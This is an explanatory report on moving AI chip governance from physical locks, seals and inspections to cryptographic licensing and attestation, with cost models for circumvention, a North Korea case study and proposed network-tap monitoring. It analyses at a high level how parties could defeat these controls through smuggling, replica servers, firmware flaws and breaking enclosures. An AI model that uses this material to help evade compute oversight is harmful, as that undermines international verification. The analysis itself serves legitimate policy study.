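# Moving AI compute controls from physical locks to cryptography and software: circumvention, cost and exit

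## What changes when control moves from the rack to the chip

AI compute controls limit what the owner of AI chips can do with them. Some controls sit outside the chip, where locks, seals, cameras or inspectors limit access to the room, the power supply or the network. Others are built into the chip's circuits or its firmware (the low-level code that runs a device) and rely on cryptographic keys. The controller holds the keys or sends the inspectors, and the governed party owns or runs the chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and researchers have proposed also controlling how chips may run after they are sold. Most of the proposals for AI chips are still on paper or at the prototype stage, although phones and servers use the underlying techniques every day.

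### The hardware

An AI accelerator is a processor that performs very large numbers of simple arithmetic operations in parallel, which is most of the work in training and running an AI model. Nvidia designs most of the accelerators in use, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them. AMD, Google, Amazon, Intel and Huawei have competing designs. Accelerators sit on circuit boards with memory and an ordinary processor that sends them work. One or more boards make up a server. A rack is a cabinet that holds a stack of servers, and a data centre is a building full of racks, with the power, cooling and networking to run them.

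*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a current example, Nvidia's NVL72, a liquid-cooled unit that fills one or two racks and links 72 accelerators. Each of its eighteen trays (flat servers that slide into the rack) carries two boards with two accelerators each. One accelerator of this generation gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. Hardware at this scale often fails. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 accelerators, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed hardware problems. Any control that keeps technicians out of a rack has to account for frequent hardware failures.

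### Why chips are a point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) bases its case for controlling chips on the fact that they, unlike datasets and algorithms, cannot be copied. Large clusters are detectable because they need megawatts of power and buildings that can cover several football fields. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count the chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Access to them is excludable because whoever holds a chip can shut everyone else out by disconnecting its network or power. Very few firms can make the chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, name TSMC for manufacturing, Nvidia for design and the Dutch firm ASML among the makers of production equipment. They also cite an estimate that high-end AI chips made up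 less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules aimed at them need hardly affect the rest of the electronics industry.

AI chips are excludable, but the power to cut off access lies with whoever possesses them, which is usually the organisation that the controller wants to limit. Physical controls take some of that possession away. On-chip controls leave the chips where they are and make their operation, or the owner's ability to prove what the chips did, depend on keys inside the device.

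The case for chips also has weak spots. An operator could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and training spread over many small sites would be harder to detect. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that chipmaking may not stay this concentrated for much longer than it would take to develop and deploy the controls. Existing rules operate without such controls. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but Ansari points out that regulators have no independent technical means of checking the figures developers report.

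### Where a control can sit

| Place | Example of a control | Whose help the controller needs | Possible on existing chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room or building | Guards, inspectors, cameras | Data-centre operator | Yes |
| Rack | Lock or seal on the cabinet, switch on its power | Data-centre operator | Yes |
| Server | Sealed tray, network card that monitors traffic | Operator and component makers | Often, with refitting |
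| Board | Security component beside the accelerator | Board or chip maker | Sometimes |
| Firmware | Code that demands a valid licence | Chip maker, who signs the code | Yes, if the chip has the right security features |
| Silicon | Security circuits within the chip | Chip designer and manufacturer | No |

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, calls direct physical control of data centres the most straightforward method. But he says commercial and strategic pressures put powerful chips in places with little oversight, where they are easier to steal or divert. A control inside the chip stays with it even if it is stolen or diverted.

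Moving the control closer to the chip brings other trade-offs. A large enclosure is quicker to design and deploy than a small one because it doesn't have to fit a particular chip, and Petrie and Aarne say that in the extreme case it could be the entire data centre. But one breach then exposes every accelerator inside, and the more accelerators the enclosure holds, the more often someone has to open it for repairs. Signals that never leave the chip are much harder to tamper with, but they are also harder for outsiders to audit because chip designs are mostly proprietary.

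### Keys, signatures and attestation

On-chip controls depend on digital signatures. The signer has two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer computes a signature from the message and the private key, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the message. The check fails if even one character of the message changes. As far as anyone knows, producing a valid signature without the private key is infeasible in practice.

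Chip makers use signatures to control which firmware a device will run. With Secure Boot, the device checks the maker's signature at start-up and loads the firmware only if the signature is valid. Rollback protection stores a version number in secure memory so that an owner cannot go back to an older release with a known flaw. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that similar mechanisms keep unauthorised applications off iPhones.

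In attestation, by contrast, the device does the signing. Its root of trust consists of a private key and the protected circuit that holds it. The device computes a short fingerprint of the code it has loaded and signs the fingerprint along with its own identity. Someone far away can then check the signature against the maker's record of genuine devices, and the fingerprint against that of the approved code. Google checks chips in its data centres in a similar way. Petrie and Aarne describe two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are extending the idea to AI training and aim to produce a signed record of the software and data that went into a model.

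A valid signature proves only that someone used the key. According to Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, anyone relying on the signature must assume that nobody in the supply chain kept or extracted a copy of the key, and that the service which vouches for genuine devices issues no false certificates. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) adds that users must trust the maker's account of the design, because commercial designs for trusted execution environments (TEEs, protected areas of a processor that can produce attestations) are not open source. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the available techniques for independently checking a finished chip and found none sufficient alone. A controller who replaces guards with attestation therefore still has to trust others, now largely the chip maker and its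 suppliers.

Physical access also remains a problem. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, Nvidia did not claim that its own version of this technology could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

### Verifying and enforcing

Controls can verify what a chip has done or enforce limits on what it can do. Outside the chip, a camera can be used for verification and a lock for enforcement. Inside the chip, verification relies on attestation, and enforcement on an operating licence, which is a signed message that lets the chip work for a set time or amount of computation. The same measuring circuit can serve both purposes. For example, the Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, describes a mechanism that estimates how much computation went into training a model. It could pass that figure to auditors, or it could block any training run above a threshold unless the developer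 has a licence.

Attestation alone does not stop an operator from breaking the rules, because the operator can run different software that produces no record. The auditor then sees only a gap in the records. Petrie and Aarne suggest addressing this by linking attestation to licensing, so that the regulator renews a chip's licence only after auditors have received evidence of compliant use.

The physical protection the hardware needs also depends on whether a claim is about past or future use. For verifying past use, they argue, tamper-evident protection is enough, because interference leaves a trace that an inspector can find. A guarantee about future use needs tamper-responsive protection, which erases keys or disables the accelerator before an intruder gets control. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, want treaty partners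 to be able to make both kinds of claim about their chips.

### Circumvention, retooling and exit

A padlock and a cryptographic licence can be compared on three measures. Ease of circumvention is how much access, money and effort it takes to defeat the control in secret. Retooling cost is the money, time and disruption of installing or replacing the control. Exit is what the governed party has left when it stops cooperating.

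Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI developers would accept an extra 1–2% in hardware costs in typical conditions, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% with strong high-level support. Time is probably the harder constraint for changes to silicon. They estimate that it would take one to four years to get a change into all leading accelerator designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years for newer chips to displace the old ones at the frontier of AI development. That makes 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturer starts work, and longer if growth in installed computing power slows. Firmware changes are faster, and *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimates that existing chips could support a basic licence check within a year if they have some fairly common security features. Retrofitting controls to existing equipment can shorten the wait, but *The Open-Weight Paradox*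 (2026) expects older chips to keep running for years with limited guarantees or none.

The location of the control matters most when a state exits the agreement. A state that expels the inspectors and cuts the locks can use its chips the same day. If the chips need new licences from abroad, they stop working when the last licence expires, unless the state's engineers defeat the check.

A governed party can leave a control regime by open exit, circumvention or substitution. Open exit is public, as when a government announces its withdrawal from a treaty and sends the inspectors home. Circumvention means evading the control in secret. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Substitution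 means buying or making chips that lack the control, and according to CNAS, the present export rules give foreign firms a reason to drop American suppliers.

A defence that works against one adversary may be worthless against another. A seal deters a smuggler who fears discovery, but not a government that no longer cares about being detected. Petrie and Aarne similarly distinguish covert from overt adversaries. They imagine a handful of trusted employees at a company cheating its regulator, perhaps hundreds of specialists in a secret state programme, and thousands once a state has openly broken its commitments.

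### Fixed cost and cost per chip

The cost of circumvention has two parts. F is the fixed cost of finding a way round the control, and c is the cost of applying that way to each chip. For N chips the total is

F + cN

In an invented example, working out how to open a physical lock unnoticed costs F = $100,000, and opening each lock costs c = $1,000 because someone has to go to it. For a software control, F is $10 million because finding the flaw takes an expert team, and c is $10 because using the flaw takes little more than loading a file.

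| Chips (N) | Cost to defeat the lock | Cost to defeat the software control |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1.1 million | $10.01 million |
| 10,000 | $10.1 million | $10.1 million |
| 100,000 | $100.1 million | $11 million |

Defeating either control costs the same at 10,000 chips, which is the difference in fixed costs ($9.9 million) divided by the difference in costs per chip ($990). Above that number, the software control is cheaper to defeat. On these figures, a controller worried about a small diverted batch would prefer the software control, and one worried about a national fleet would prefer the locks.

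A control in the chip can still have a high c, depending on the cheapest attack the design leaves open. If an attacker can steal the key that signs the licences, c falls almost to nothing. If the only way in is to alter each chip with laboratory equipment, both F and c are high. Petrie's proposal to spread thousands of independent security blocks through every accelerator aims for the second outcome, because he thinks firmware controls can have single points of failure.

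Failed attempts push c up further. Suppose an attempt costs a, succeeds with probability s, and ruins a chip worth v when it fails. Each chip successfully freed then costs (a + (1 − s)v)/s on average. With invented values of a = $1,000, s = 80% and v = $30,000, that comes to $8,750, most of it the price of ruined chips. This is why some hardware is designed to disable itself when someone interferes with it.

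The number of devices an attacker must compromise depends on the attacker's purpose. Petrie and Aarne observe that one compromised device may be enough to steal a model, while escaping a licensing regime could require modifying thousands or millions of accelerators.

The formula leaves out the chance of detection, which also grows with N. If a governed party has altered 1% of its chips, and inspectors examine 300 at random and recognise every altered one, the probability that they find at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This is a reason to prefer controls that leave traces when someone defeats them. A firmware exploit may leave none, and a company caught with one can sometimes pass it off as an accidental bug.

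It also leaves out the chance that the controller patches the flaw. A patch makes the cheapest software attacks less useful. Once the corrected firmware is installed, the $10 million has bought the attacker only the months before the patch, and the attacker must pay F again for the next flaw. But Petrie and Aarne point out that an operator can decline a voluntary update, so the controller needs a way to make the chip's continued operation depend on installing it. A flaw in the silicon itself may be impossible to fix with an update. And after an open exit, the governed party has no reason to install updates, so its engineers can take their time over a single flaw and then use it on every chip they have.

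## Locked and sealed enclosures around racks

A physical licensing lock would keep a rack of AI chips closed, unpowered or disconnected until a named authority permitted its use. There is no public sign that anyone has installed one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) categorizes the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven of the proposals call for on-site inspectors, five for tamper-proof cameras and four for off-switches, but rack locks are not one of its categories. The closest proposals would license a group of chips electronically or seal the cabinet that holds them, and a licensing lock would combine the two.

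### How a licensing lock would work

The simplest version locks the cabinet door or the server covers. This stops the operator from swapping or altering parts, but the rack keeps computing whether or not anyone has permission to use it. A lock on the power feed stops the computing. It could be a switch in a sealed box that passes current only while a permit is valid. The switch must be between the rack and every source of electricity, including the building's batteries and generators, or the operator could run the rack on backup power.

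A lock on the network link is milder because it cuts the rack off from other racks and outside users but leaves it running. The operator of a disconnected NVL72 could still train or run a fairly large model on its 72 accelerators. A network lock would therefore suit a rule against very large training runs better than a ban on all use.

The permit could be a code, a signed message or a key that an inspector brings. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues discuss signed licences for single chips and for pods, which are groups of dozens to hundreds of AI chips that work together. They generally prefer pods, because the most important models need more than one chip. The licensing body could send a fresh cryptographic challenge at each renewal, so that the operator cannot stockpile permits. A late request could trigger an inspection, since it might mean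 that someone has tampered with the hardware. But AI chips often break down, and Harack and colleagues caution that a lost connection is not reliable evidence of tampering.

A controller with the only key for issuing permits could shut down a rival's data centre during an unrelated dispute. Harack and colleagues note that the governed party could run the licensing system itself, as long as the other side can see what it does. Another option is to split the key. The University of Cambridge describes a proposal to require several parties' consent before anyone could unlock computing power for particularly risky training runs, an idea familiar from nuclear weapons. Splitting the key protects the governed party from a single hostile controller, but if every holder has to agree, one obstructive holder can keep the racks off.

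The designers also have to decide what happens when a permit lapses. A lock that cuts the power can halt a cluster worth hundreds of millions of dollars because an inspector is late or a data link fails. If the lock only raises an alarm, the governed party can ignore it. A grace period makes accidental shutdowns less likely, but it also gives a cheating party extra days of use.

### Enclosures that record or resist tampering

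A lock doesn't help if the operator can take off a side panel and rewire the rack, so it needs an enclosure around it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tamper-proof server enclosures among the things that someone still has to design and manufacture.

Tamper-evident enclosures are the easier kind to build. Petrie and Aarne expect that they would need no battery or self-destruct mechanism. They suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material, and data centres typically have cameras already. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, proposes another method in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). The maker embeds a component in clear resin full of reflective particles, and the auditor records their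 exact pattern. Anyone who breaks the resin would have to reproduce the pattern to hide the damage. The resin offers no protection if someone altered the component before the resin set.

A tamper-responsive enclosure must detect an intrusion and respond to it. In one design, a fine conductor winds through the enclosure wall, and a circuit continuously measures the conductor's capacitance or resistance. A hole in the wall disturbs the conductor and changes the reading. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation or sudden temperature changes. A battery powers the circuit and sensors when mains power is off.

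How an enclosure should respond to tampering depends on its purpose. If it protects confidential data, it has to erase the data and the keys and also report the intrusion, so that nobody keeps using an accelerator that may be compromised. If it supports a commitment about how the chips will run in future, it has to disable the accelerator permanently before the intruder can remove the controls. Petrie and Aarne describe capacitors that would send a destructive voltage through critical parts of the chip, which engineers could retrofit to existing designs. They also describe antifuses, tiny one-way switches inside the chip that can permanently disable it, but chip designers would have to build those in from the start.

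The enclosure wall can also generate the key. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a component that derives a secret number from small physical irregularities that nobody can copy exactly. Chip makers usually build PUFs from memory cells, but Petrie and Aarne suggest using the electrical properties of a conductive mesh in the wall. Damage to the mesh would change these properties, so the device could no longer regenerate the key it needs to sign attestations and decrypt its data. This works without a battery, but generating the key may take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in closer to milliseconds.

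Losing the key disables the accelerator only if the accelerator cannot run without something the key decrypts, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this would stop a sophisticated adversary, who could use one working copy of the firmware on every device. One rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it. In the cost formula, F is the cost of one leak and c is close to zero.

### From one chip to a whole building

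Petrie and Aarne compare boundaries around a single chip, a circuit board, a tray, a rack and larger groups, up to an entire data centre. A chip-scale enclosure can go on early in the supply chain, before anyone can divert unprotected parts. Tampering with the chip's logic would then probably require advanced laboratory equipment. Larger enclosures are quicker to deploy, especially if they match standard tray or rack dimensions.

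Meta's Llama 3 run, which used 16,000 accelerators over 54 days, gives a rough idea of how much more often a larger enclosure would need opening for repairs. If the run had 300 hardware faults, a round figure slightly below the real one, and every fault required opening an enclosure, there would be one opening per 2,880 accelerator-days.

| Boundary | Accelerators inside | Average time between openings |
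|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 1 | 7.9 years |
| One NVL72 tray | 4 | 2 years |
| One NVL72 unit | 72 | 40 days |
| Pod of eight NVL72 units | 576 | 5 days |
| Cluster the size of Meta's | 16,000 | 4 hours |

These intervals are pessimistic because a restart clears many faults. Newer hardware may also fail at a different rate. Still, at these rates a 72-accelerator unit would have about 36 faults in four years, so a controller could hardly seal a rack for its working life. Petrie and Aarne suggest installing spare accelerators so that the system can tolerate a few failures, as solid-state drives do with spare memory. They expect this to be easier in an NVL72, where the accelerators connect through a central hub, than in the grid layout Google uses for its own chips, where one failed device disrupts the routing of data.

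The alternative is to let people in under supervision. Harack and colleagues think an inspector would have to watch hardware replacements inside a pod, and they want further research on how much this would slow operators down. They also sketch an idea they call highly speculative, a data centre in a shipping container for military users who want to keep its location secret. Both sides would inspect the hardware before the owner sealed the container and took it away. The agreement could require the owner to bring it back for reinspection whenever the container lost contact for more than a set time. Faulty parts would have to wait for such a visit or stay broken.

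A large enclosure also lowers the attacker's cost per chip. In the introduction's invented example, opening a lock unnoticed costs $1,000. At that price, freeing 100,000 chips costs about $100 million if every chip has its own lock, but only about $1.4 million if each 72-chip rack has a single lock, because the attacker has to open only 1,389 of them.

Retrofitting racks with a large enclosure could be cheap. MIRI sketches a sheet-metal box around eight racks, with maintenance doors, filters on the power cables and a tempered glass plate under each rack that shatters if someone drills up through the floor. The parts would cost roughly $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1–0.5% of the price of the racks at $4 million each. That is less than the 1–2% that Petrie and Aarne guess developers would typically accept. But the estimate comes from a three-week research project and leaves out guards and inspectors.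 Nobody has yet built a prototype and attacked it. The box is meant to stop hidden signals from bypassing network monitors, so it would need stronger walls and locks to keep out a determined owner.

Rack-sized enclosures already exist for other purposes. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a specification for protecting AI models from capable attackers, calls for shielded racks that meet a US National Security Agency specification. The owner of those racks wants the protection and holds the keys, but under a treaty the owner might be the attacker, with control of the building and as much time as it wants.

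### Heat and the best available products

The accelerators alone in one NVL72 unit can produce about 86 kilowatts of heat, at up to 1,200 watts each. This heat has to leave through an enclosure that is supposed to have no usable openings. A secure layer between the chip and its cooling plate must be very thin and conduct heat very well. If the layer also surrounds the cooling plate, air or liquid has to cross it.

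For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool. A radio sensor could check that the foam's shape has not changed. For liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through a similar barrier. Alternatively, the liquid inside could circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat to a second loop at the enclosure wall, so no pipe would run from outside to the chips.

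The best-tested enclosures protect cryptographic hardware. FIPS 140 is the US government's security standard for such devices, and level 4 is its highest rating. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at that level, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although someone had broken an older IBM model. The makers publish little about how the defences work, so outsiders cannot easily judge them. Engineers would also have to adapt the techniques to the shape and heat of AI accelerators.

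Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but they find it hard to estimate how much it would cost to defeat each additional device. At $1,000 per rack, a state could free 100,000 accelerators for $1.4 million, as above. At $1 million per rack, it would pay about $1.4 billion, and might prefer to buy uncontrolled chips if it could get them. Without an estimate, a treaty designer can't tell whether a tamper-responsive rack would hold a state back or only delay it.

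### The record of seals

A seal is much weaker than a tamper-responsive enclosure because it is only meant to show that someone opened the door. From the 1990s, Roger Johnston and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, tested more than 200 kinds of seal that companies and governments used on cargo, equipment and hazardous material. They found that one practiced person with cheap tools and access to the seal could often defeat it within minutes. Expensive electronic seals were not reliably better than simple ones. Inspectors were much better at detecting tampering when they knew what signs to look for and had time to examine the seal closely.

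A controller can tell little about a seal's protection from its price. A glance at an unbroken seal is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with it, especially if the operator has had months alone with it. Cameras help because an attacker then has to defeat both the cameras and the seal at once. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, but they think it would probably be difficult to break the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without detection. The controller therefore has to rely on regular checks and on the number of seals an attacker must break.

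### Why random inspection works at scale

Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and set up cameras immediately if the host state gave them access. The inspectors would not need to check every chip.

Suppose that someone has altered a fraction p of the units, and an inspector picks n of them at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − p of landing on an unaltered unit. The probability that all n picks do so is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one altered unit is

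P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of the units are altered, 60 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. That chance is almost the same for a fleet of 10,000 racks as for a million, although 5% of a million is 50,000 altered racks. The attacker's chance of being caught depends on the share it alters, so large-scale cheating is risky even when inspectors see only a tiny part of the fleet.

The formula assumes that an inspector recognises every altered unit. If an inspector who checks an altered unit recognises it only with probability r, p becomes p × r, and more checks are needed.

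| Share of units altered | Checks needed for a 95% chance, every check reliable | Checks needed if inspectors miss half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Sampling offers little protection when an attacker needs to alter only one unit. If a spy needs a single open rack out of 10,000 to steal a model, 60 random checks have a 0.6% chance of finding it. Repeated visits help if the alteration is permanent. With 1% of units altered, one round of 60 checks has a 45% chance of finding at least one, and six rounds have a 97% chance.

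More reliable checks cost more. MIRI's proposal starts with external inspections of most pods, for example by switching on a radio transmitter inside the enclosure and measuring what leaks out. Opening a server takes it out of service for a while but can reveal undeclared parts. X-rays allow a comparison with a known good component. Inspectors may have to take a part to pieces to find hardware hidden deep inside it. MIRI estimates that tearing down ten racks would disassemble or destroy tens of millions of dollars of equipment each time. If 5% of racks were altered, ten teardowns would have a 40% chance of finding at least one. Reaching 95% would take 59 racks, or $236 million of hardware at MIRI's price. Inspectors could spend less by taking apart only the cheaper components where something might be hidden.

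An inspector can also be shown a replica instead of the real equipment. A 2026 US indictment accused three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Checking serial numbers would not detect a good replica (r = 0), and checking more servers would only add false reassurance.

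Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the machines work, check the labels for tampering and verify the identity of the people who show them round. They also suggest asking owners at short notice to send back particular chips so that inspectors can examine them elsewhere. Both methods depend on an accurate list of the chips that should be there. They would reserve visits, which are expensive and take many staff, for high-risk exports and cases where something already looks wrong.

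### Cutting the power

If inspections leave doubts about how chips are being used, the controller can insist that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that operators power down any hardware whose use inspectors cannot verify, and that inspectors keep checking that it stays off. As a last resort, the operator would shut down the whole facility. They expect shutdown to work reliably because the agreement would first gather the chips into monitored sites, where the operator can cut the power from a single point.

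Cutting a site's power requires no new technology and works on every kind of chip. It also stops all permitted work at the site, so a controller would hesitate to do it over a minor suspicion. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether it is technically feasible and set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, but sovereignty determines who controls the switch. If the operator answers to a government that has decided to leave the agreement, nobody on site will cut the power. Inspectors could control the switch instead, but only until the government sends them home, after which local electricians can bypass it.

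### North Korea leaves, 2002–03

North Korea did much the same with its nuclear facilities. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it had shut down its small reactor at Yongbyon and the plant that could extract plutonium from the reactor's used fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, monitored the shutdown with seals, cameras and resident inspectors. About 8,000 used fuel rods lay in sealed canisters in a storage pond. The agreement broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret uranium enrichment programme and the consortium supplying it with fuel oil under the deal stopped deliveries.

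On 12 December 2002, North Korea announced that it would restart the reactor and asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras. On 22 December the IAEA reported that North Korea had cut most of the seals at the reactor and disrupted the cameras. Within days it had done the same at the storage pond, the fuel factory and the plutonium plant. It ordered the inspectors out on 27 December, and they left on 31 December. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed its withdrawal would take effect the next day.

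North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty only 19 days after the IAEA reported the cut seals, and other governments could follow every step. The equipment still worked, and the reactor was running again by the end of February 2003 after more than eight years out of use. In October 2003 North Korea said that it had finished extracting plutonium from the 8,000 fuel rods, and American visitors saw the empty storage pond the following January. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

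The seals and cameras had worked as the IAEA intended. For eight years they had shown that the fuel was still in the pond, and they gave immediate warning when that was about to change. They could not reveal a uranium programme at sites where the IAEA had no equipment, or stop anyone from using the reactor. Stopping its use was up to other governments. The IAEA referred the matter to the UN Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006.

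An AI agreement could treat such behaviour as a breach in itself. Baker and colleagues note that the other parties can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. They would then not need to prove what the chips are doing after the inspectors have left. But they would probably have less time to respond than in the nuclear case. North Korea needed about two months to restart its reactor and longer to extract the plutonium. Engineers could restart intact racks within hours or days, although a large training run would still take weeks or months.

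A tamper-responsive enclosure could make leaving more expensive for a state, but only in combination with a licensing lock. The enclosure reacts only to a break-in, so a departing state whose racks already have power and a network connection can leave the doors shut and keep using the racks. If the lock inside cuts the power when the permit lapses, the state has to break in, and the enclosure may then destroy the chips.

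The state could still try, and after an open exit it would no longer have to hide its attempts. Suppose each attempt costs $100,000 and ruins a $4 million rack when it fails. At a 50% success rate, each working rack costs $4.2 million on average, slightly more than a new one. But a state with hundreds of racks can afford to ruin quite a few while its engineers learn, and if practice raises the success rate to 90%, the average cost falls to about $560,000.

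## Monitors fitted around chips that are not trusted

Locks and seals can keep a rack shut, but they do not show what the chips inside are computing. Cryptographic records could show that, and either circuits in the chip or separate devices around it could produce them. Harack and colleagues think both approaches are worth researching, but they expect rival states to agree more easily on separate devices, because the two sides could inspect those together. Such monitoring is still a proposal, although it would build on mature networking and cryptographic technology.

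### Why a finished chip is hard to check

A leading AI chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers. An examiner can scan one layer under a microscope, then remove it to reach the next, but this destroys the chip. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody knows how to check the whole structure without ruining the chip, or how to prove that two chips are identical. So a state could take dozens of chips apart, find nothing wrong and still not know what is in the ones it plans to use.

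The state could instead ask to watch the chips being designed and made, but a foreign inspector might learn trade secrets that give Nvidia and TSMC part of their lead. Their home governments would see that as an economic and even a military risk. On-chip controls therefore require the governed party to trust a chipmaker that may answer to a rival. If the governed party's own industry makes the chips, the controller has to trust that industry.

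Baker and colleagues offer a partial way round this. If makers disclosed their designs, inspectors could tear down a random sample of chips and check them against those designs. To save time, laboratories could strip several copies at once, each to a different layer, and scan only the security circuits. Whether a sample is enough depends on how many chips have been altered. A hidden off-switch in every chip would be present in the first one examined. If one chip in a thousand were altered, inspectors would have to tear down about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. At $30,000 a chip, that would destroy $90 million of hardware. Yet a single altered chip may be enough to expose the data of a whole pod.

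Even an honest chipmaker's security features can have accidental flaws. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in comparable features of Intel and AMD processors. If a flaw in the silicon were serious enough, the only remedy might be new chips. Replacing 4 million accelerators, roughly the number Nvidia shipped to data centres in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. A flawed monitor outside the chip should be much cheaper to replace, and its designers can put security ahead of speed.

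### Recording what goes in and out

A network tap is a device on a data link that logs what passes through it. In the scheme that Harack and colleagues propose, the tap also computes a cryptographic commitment, a short string that reveals nothing about the data but matches only that data. The governed party can then keep its records secret, but it cannot change them later without the controller noticing. Combined with the checks on computing work that Baker and colleagues describe, the procedure would have five steps:

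1. Inspectors from both sides examine a pod and its cabling. Enclosures, cameras and repeat inspections then keep other links closed.
2. The tap records the traffic, or a random sample of it, and sends the controller only the commitments.
3. The governed party declares what the pod was doing, such as running a particular model or training one with stated code and data.
4. The governed party later gives the full records to a trusted machine, which checks them against the commitments.
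5. The machine re-runs randomly chosen parts of the declared work, compares the results with the records and tests whether the work followed the agreed rules. It reports the verdict to both sides and deletes the data.

Suppose an agreement lets a pod answer questions only with an approved model. The trusted machine could run the approved model on a recorded question and check whether its answer matches the recorded one. Small differences between runs are normal on AI hardware, but Baker and colleagues think engineers could control this randomness at low cost.

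The trusted machine would stand in a neutral data centre that both sides inspect and guard. Harack and colleagues propose protecting the secrets there with confidential computing, a chip feature that prevents the machine's operator from reading data while a program runs on it. Nvidia already sells chips with this feature. The scheme therefore still depends on security inside a leading chip, but only at one closely watched site rather than in every rack.

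The taps contain chips too. A monitor can often use older, simpler chips, which inspectors can examine or the two sides can manufacture together. But the fastest links may need advanced chips, and Harack and colleagues leave open whether rivals could trust existing high-speed network equipment. They suggest putting two or three independently designed taps on the same link, with an alarm if their commitments differ. This would also make circumvention more expensive. If every pod used the same tap, an attacker could pay once to find a flaw (F) and then use it everywhere at little extra cost (c). With independent designs, the attacker would need flaws in all of them that produce the same false record.

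Where to place the monitors is also a compromise between how much they capture and how easily they can be fitted. Taps between single accelerators would capture the most, but the data there moves at around a terabyte per second, and fitting them would mean redesigning proprietary connections. Links between servers carry about 100 gigabytes per second and are easier to modify. That would still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so Baker and colleagues would keep only samples or analyse the traffic as it passes. Traffic at the edge of a pod can be much lighter. MIRI estimates that a pod serving customers needs only a few gigabits per second, though pods that train a model together exchange far more. However, a controller that monitors only the edge misses what the chips inside the pod send one another.

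### How close the monitors are to working

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could eventually detect violations largely on its own. Their 2025 working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and had not been peer reviewed. It covers rules on work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months.

| Layer | What it would examine | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
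| Security features in the chip | The chip's own signed records of its work | Some features on sale, probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Data moving between chips or servers | Suitable taps still to find or design; analysis unsolved |
| Analogue sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Sensors and tests for faked records still to develop |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | Ready to use, reliability unclear |
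| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Long precedent, reliability unclear |
| National intelligence | Evidence from spying and intercepted signals | In use for other purposes, reliability unclear |

The hardest problem for network taps is working out from the traffic whether a cluster ran the declared program and nothing else. Baker and colleagues call this unsolved. It is harder still if the accelerators encrypt what they send one another, because the tap's recordings are then unreadable unless the operator shares the keys. Sharing them could weaken the operator's security.

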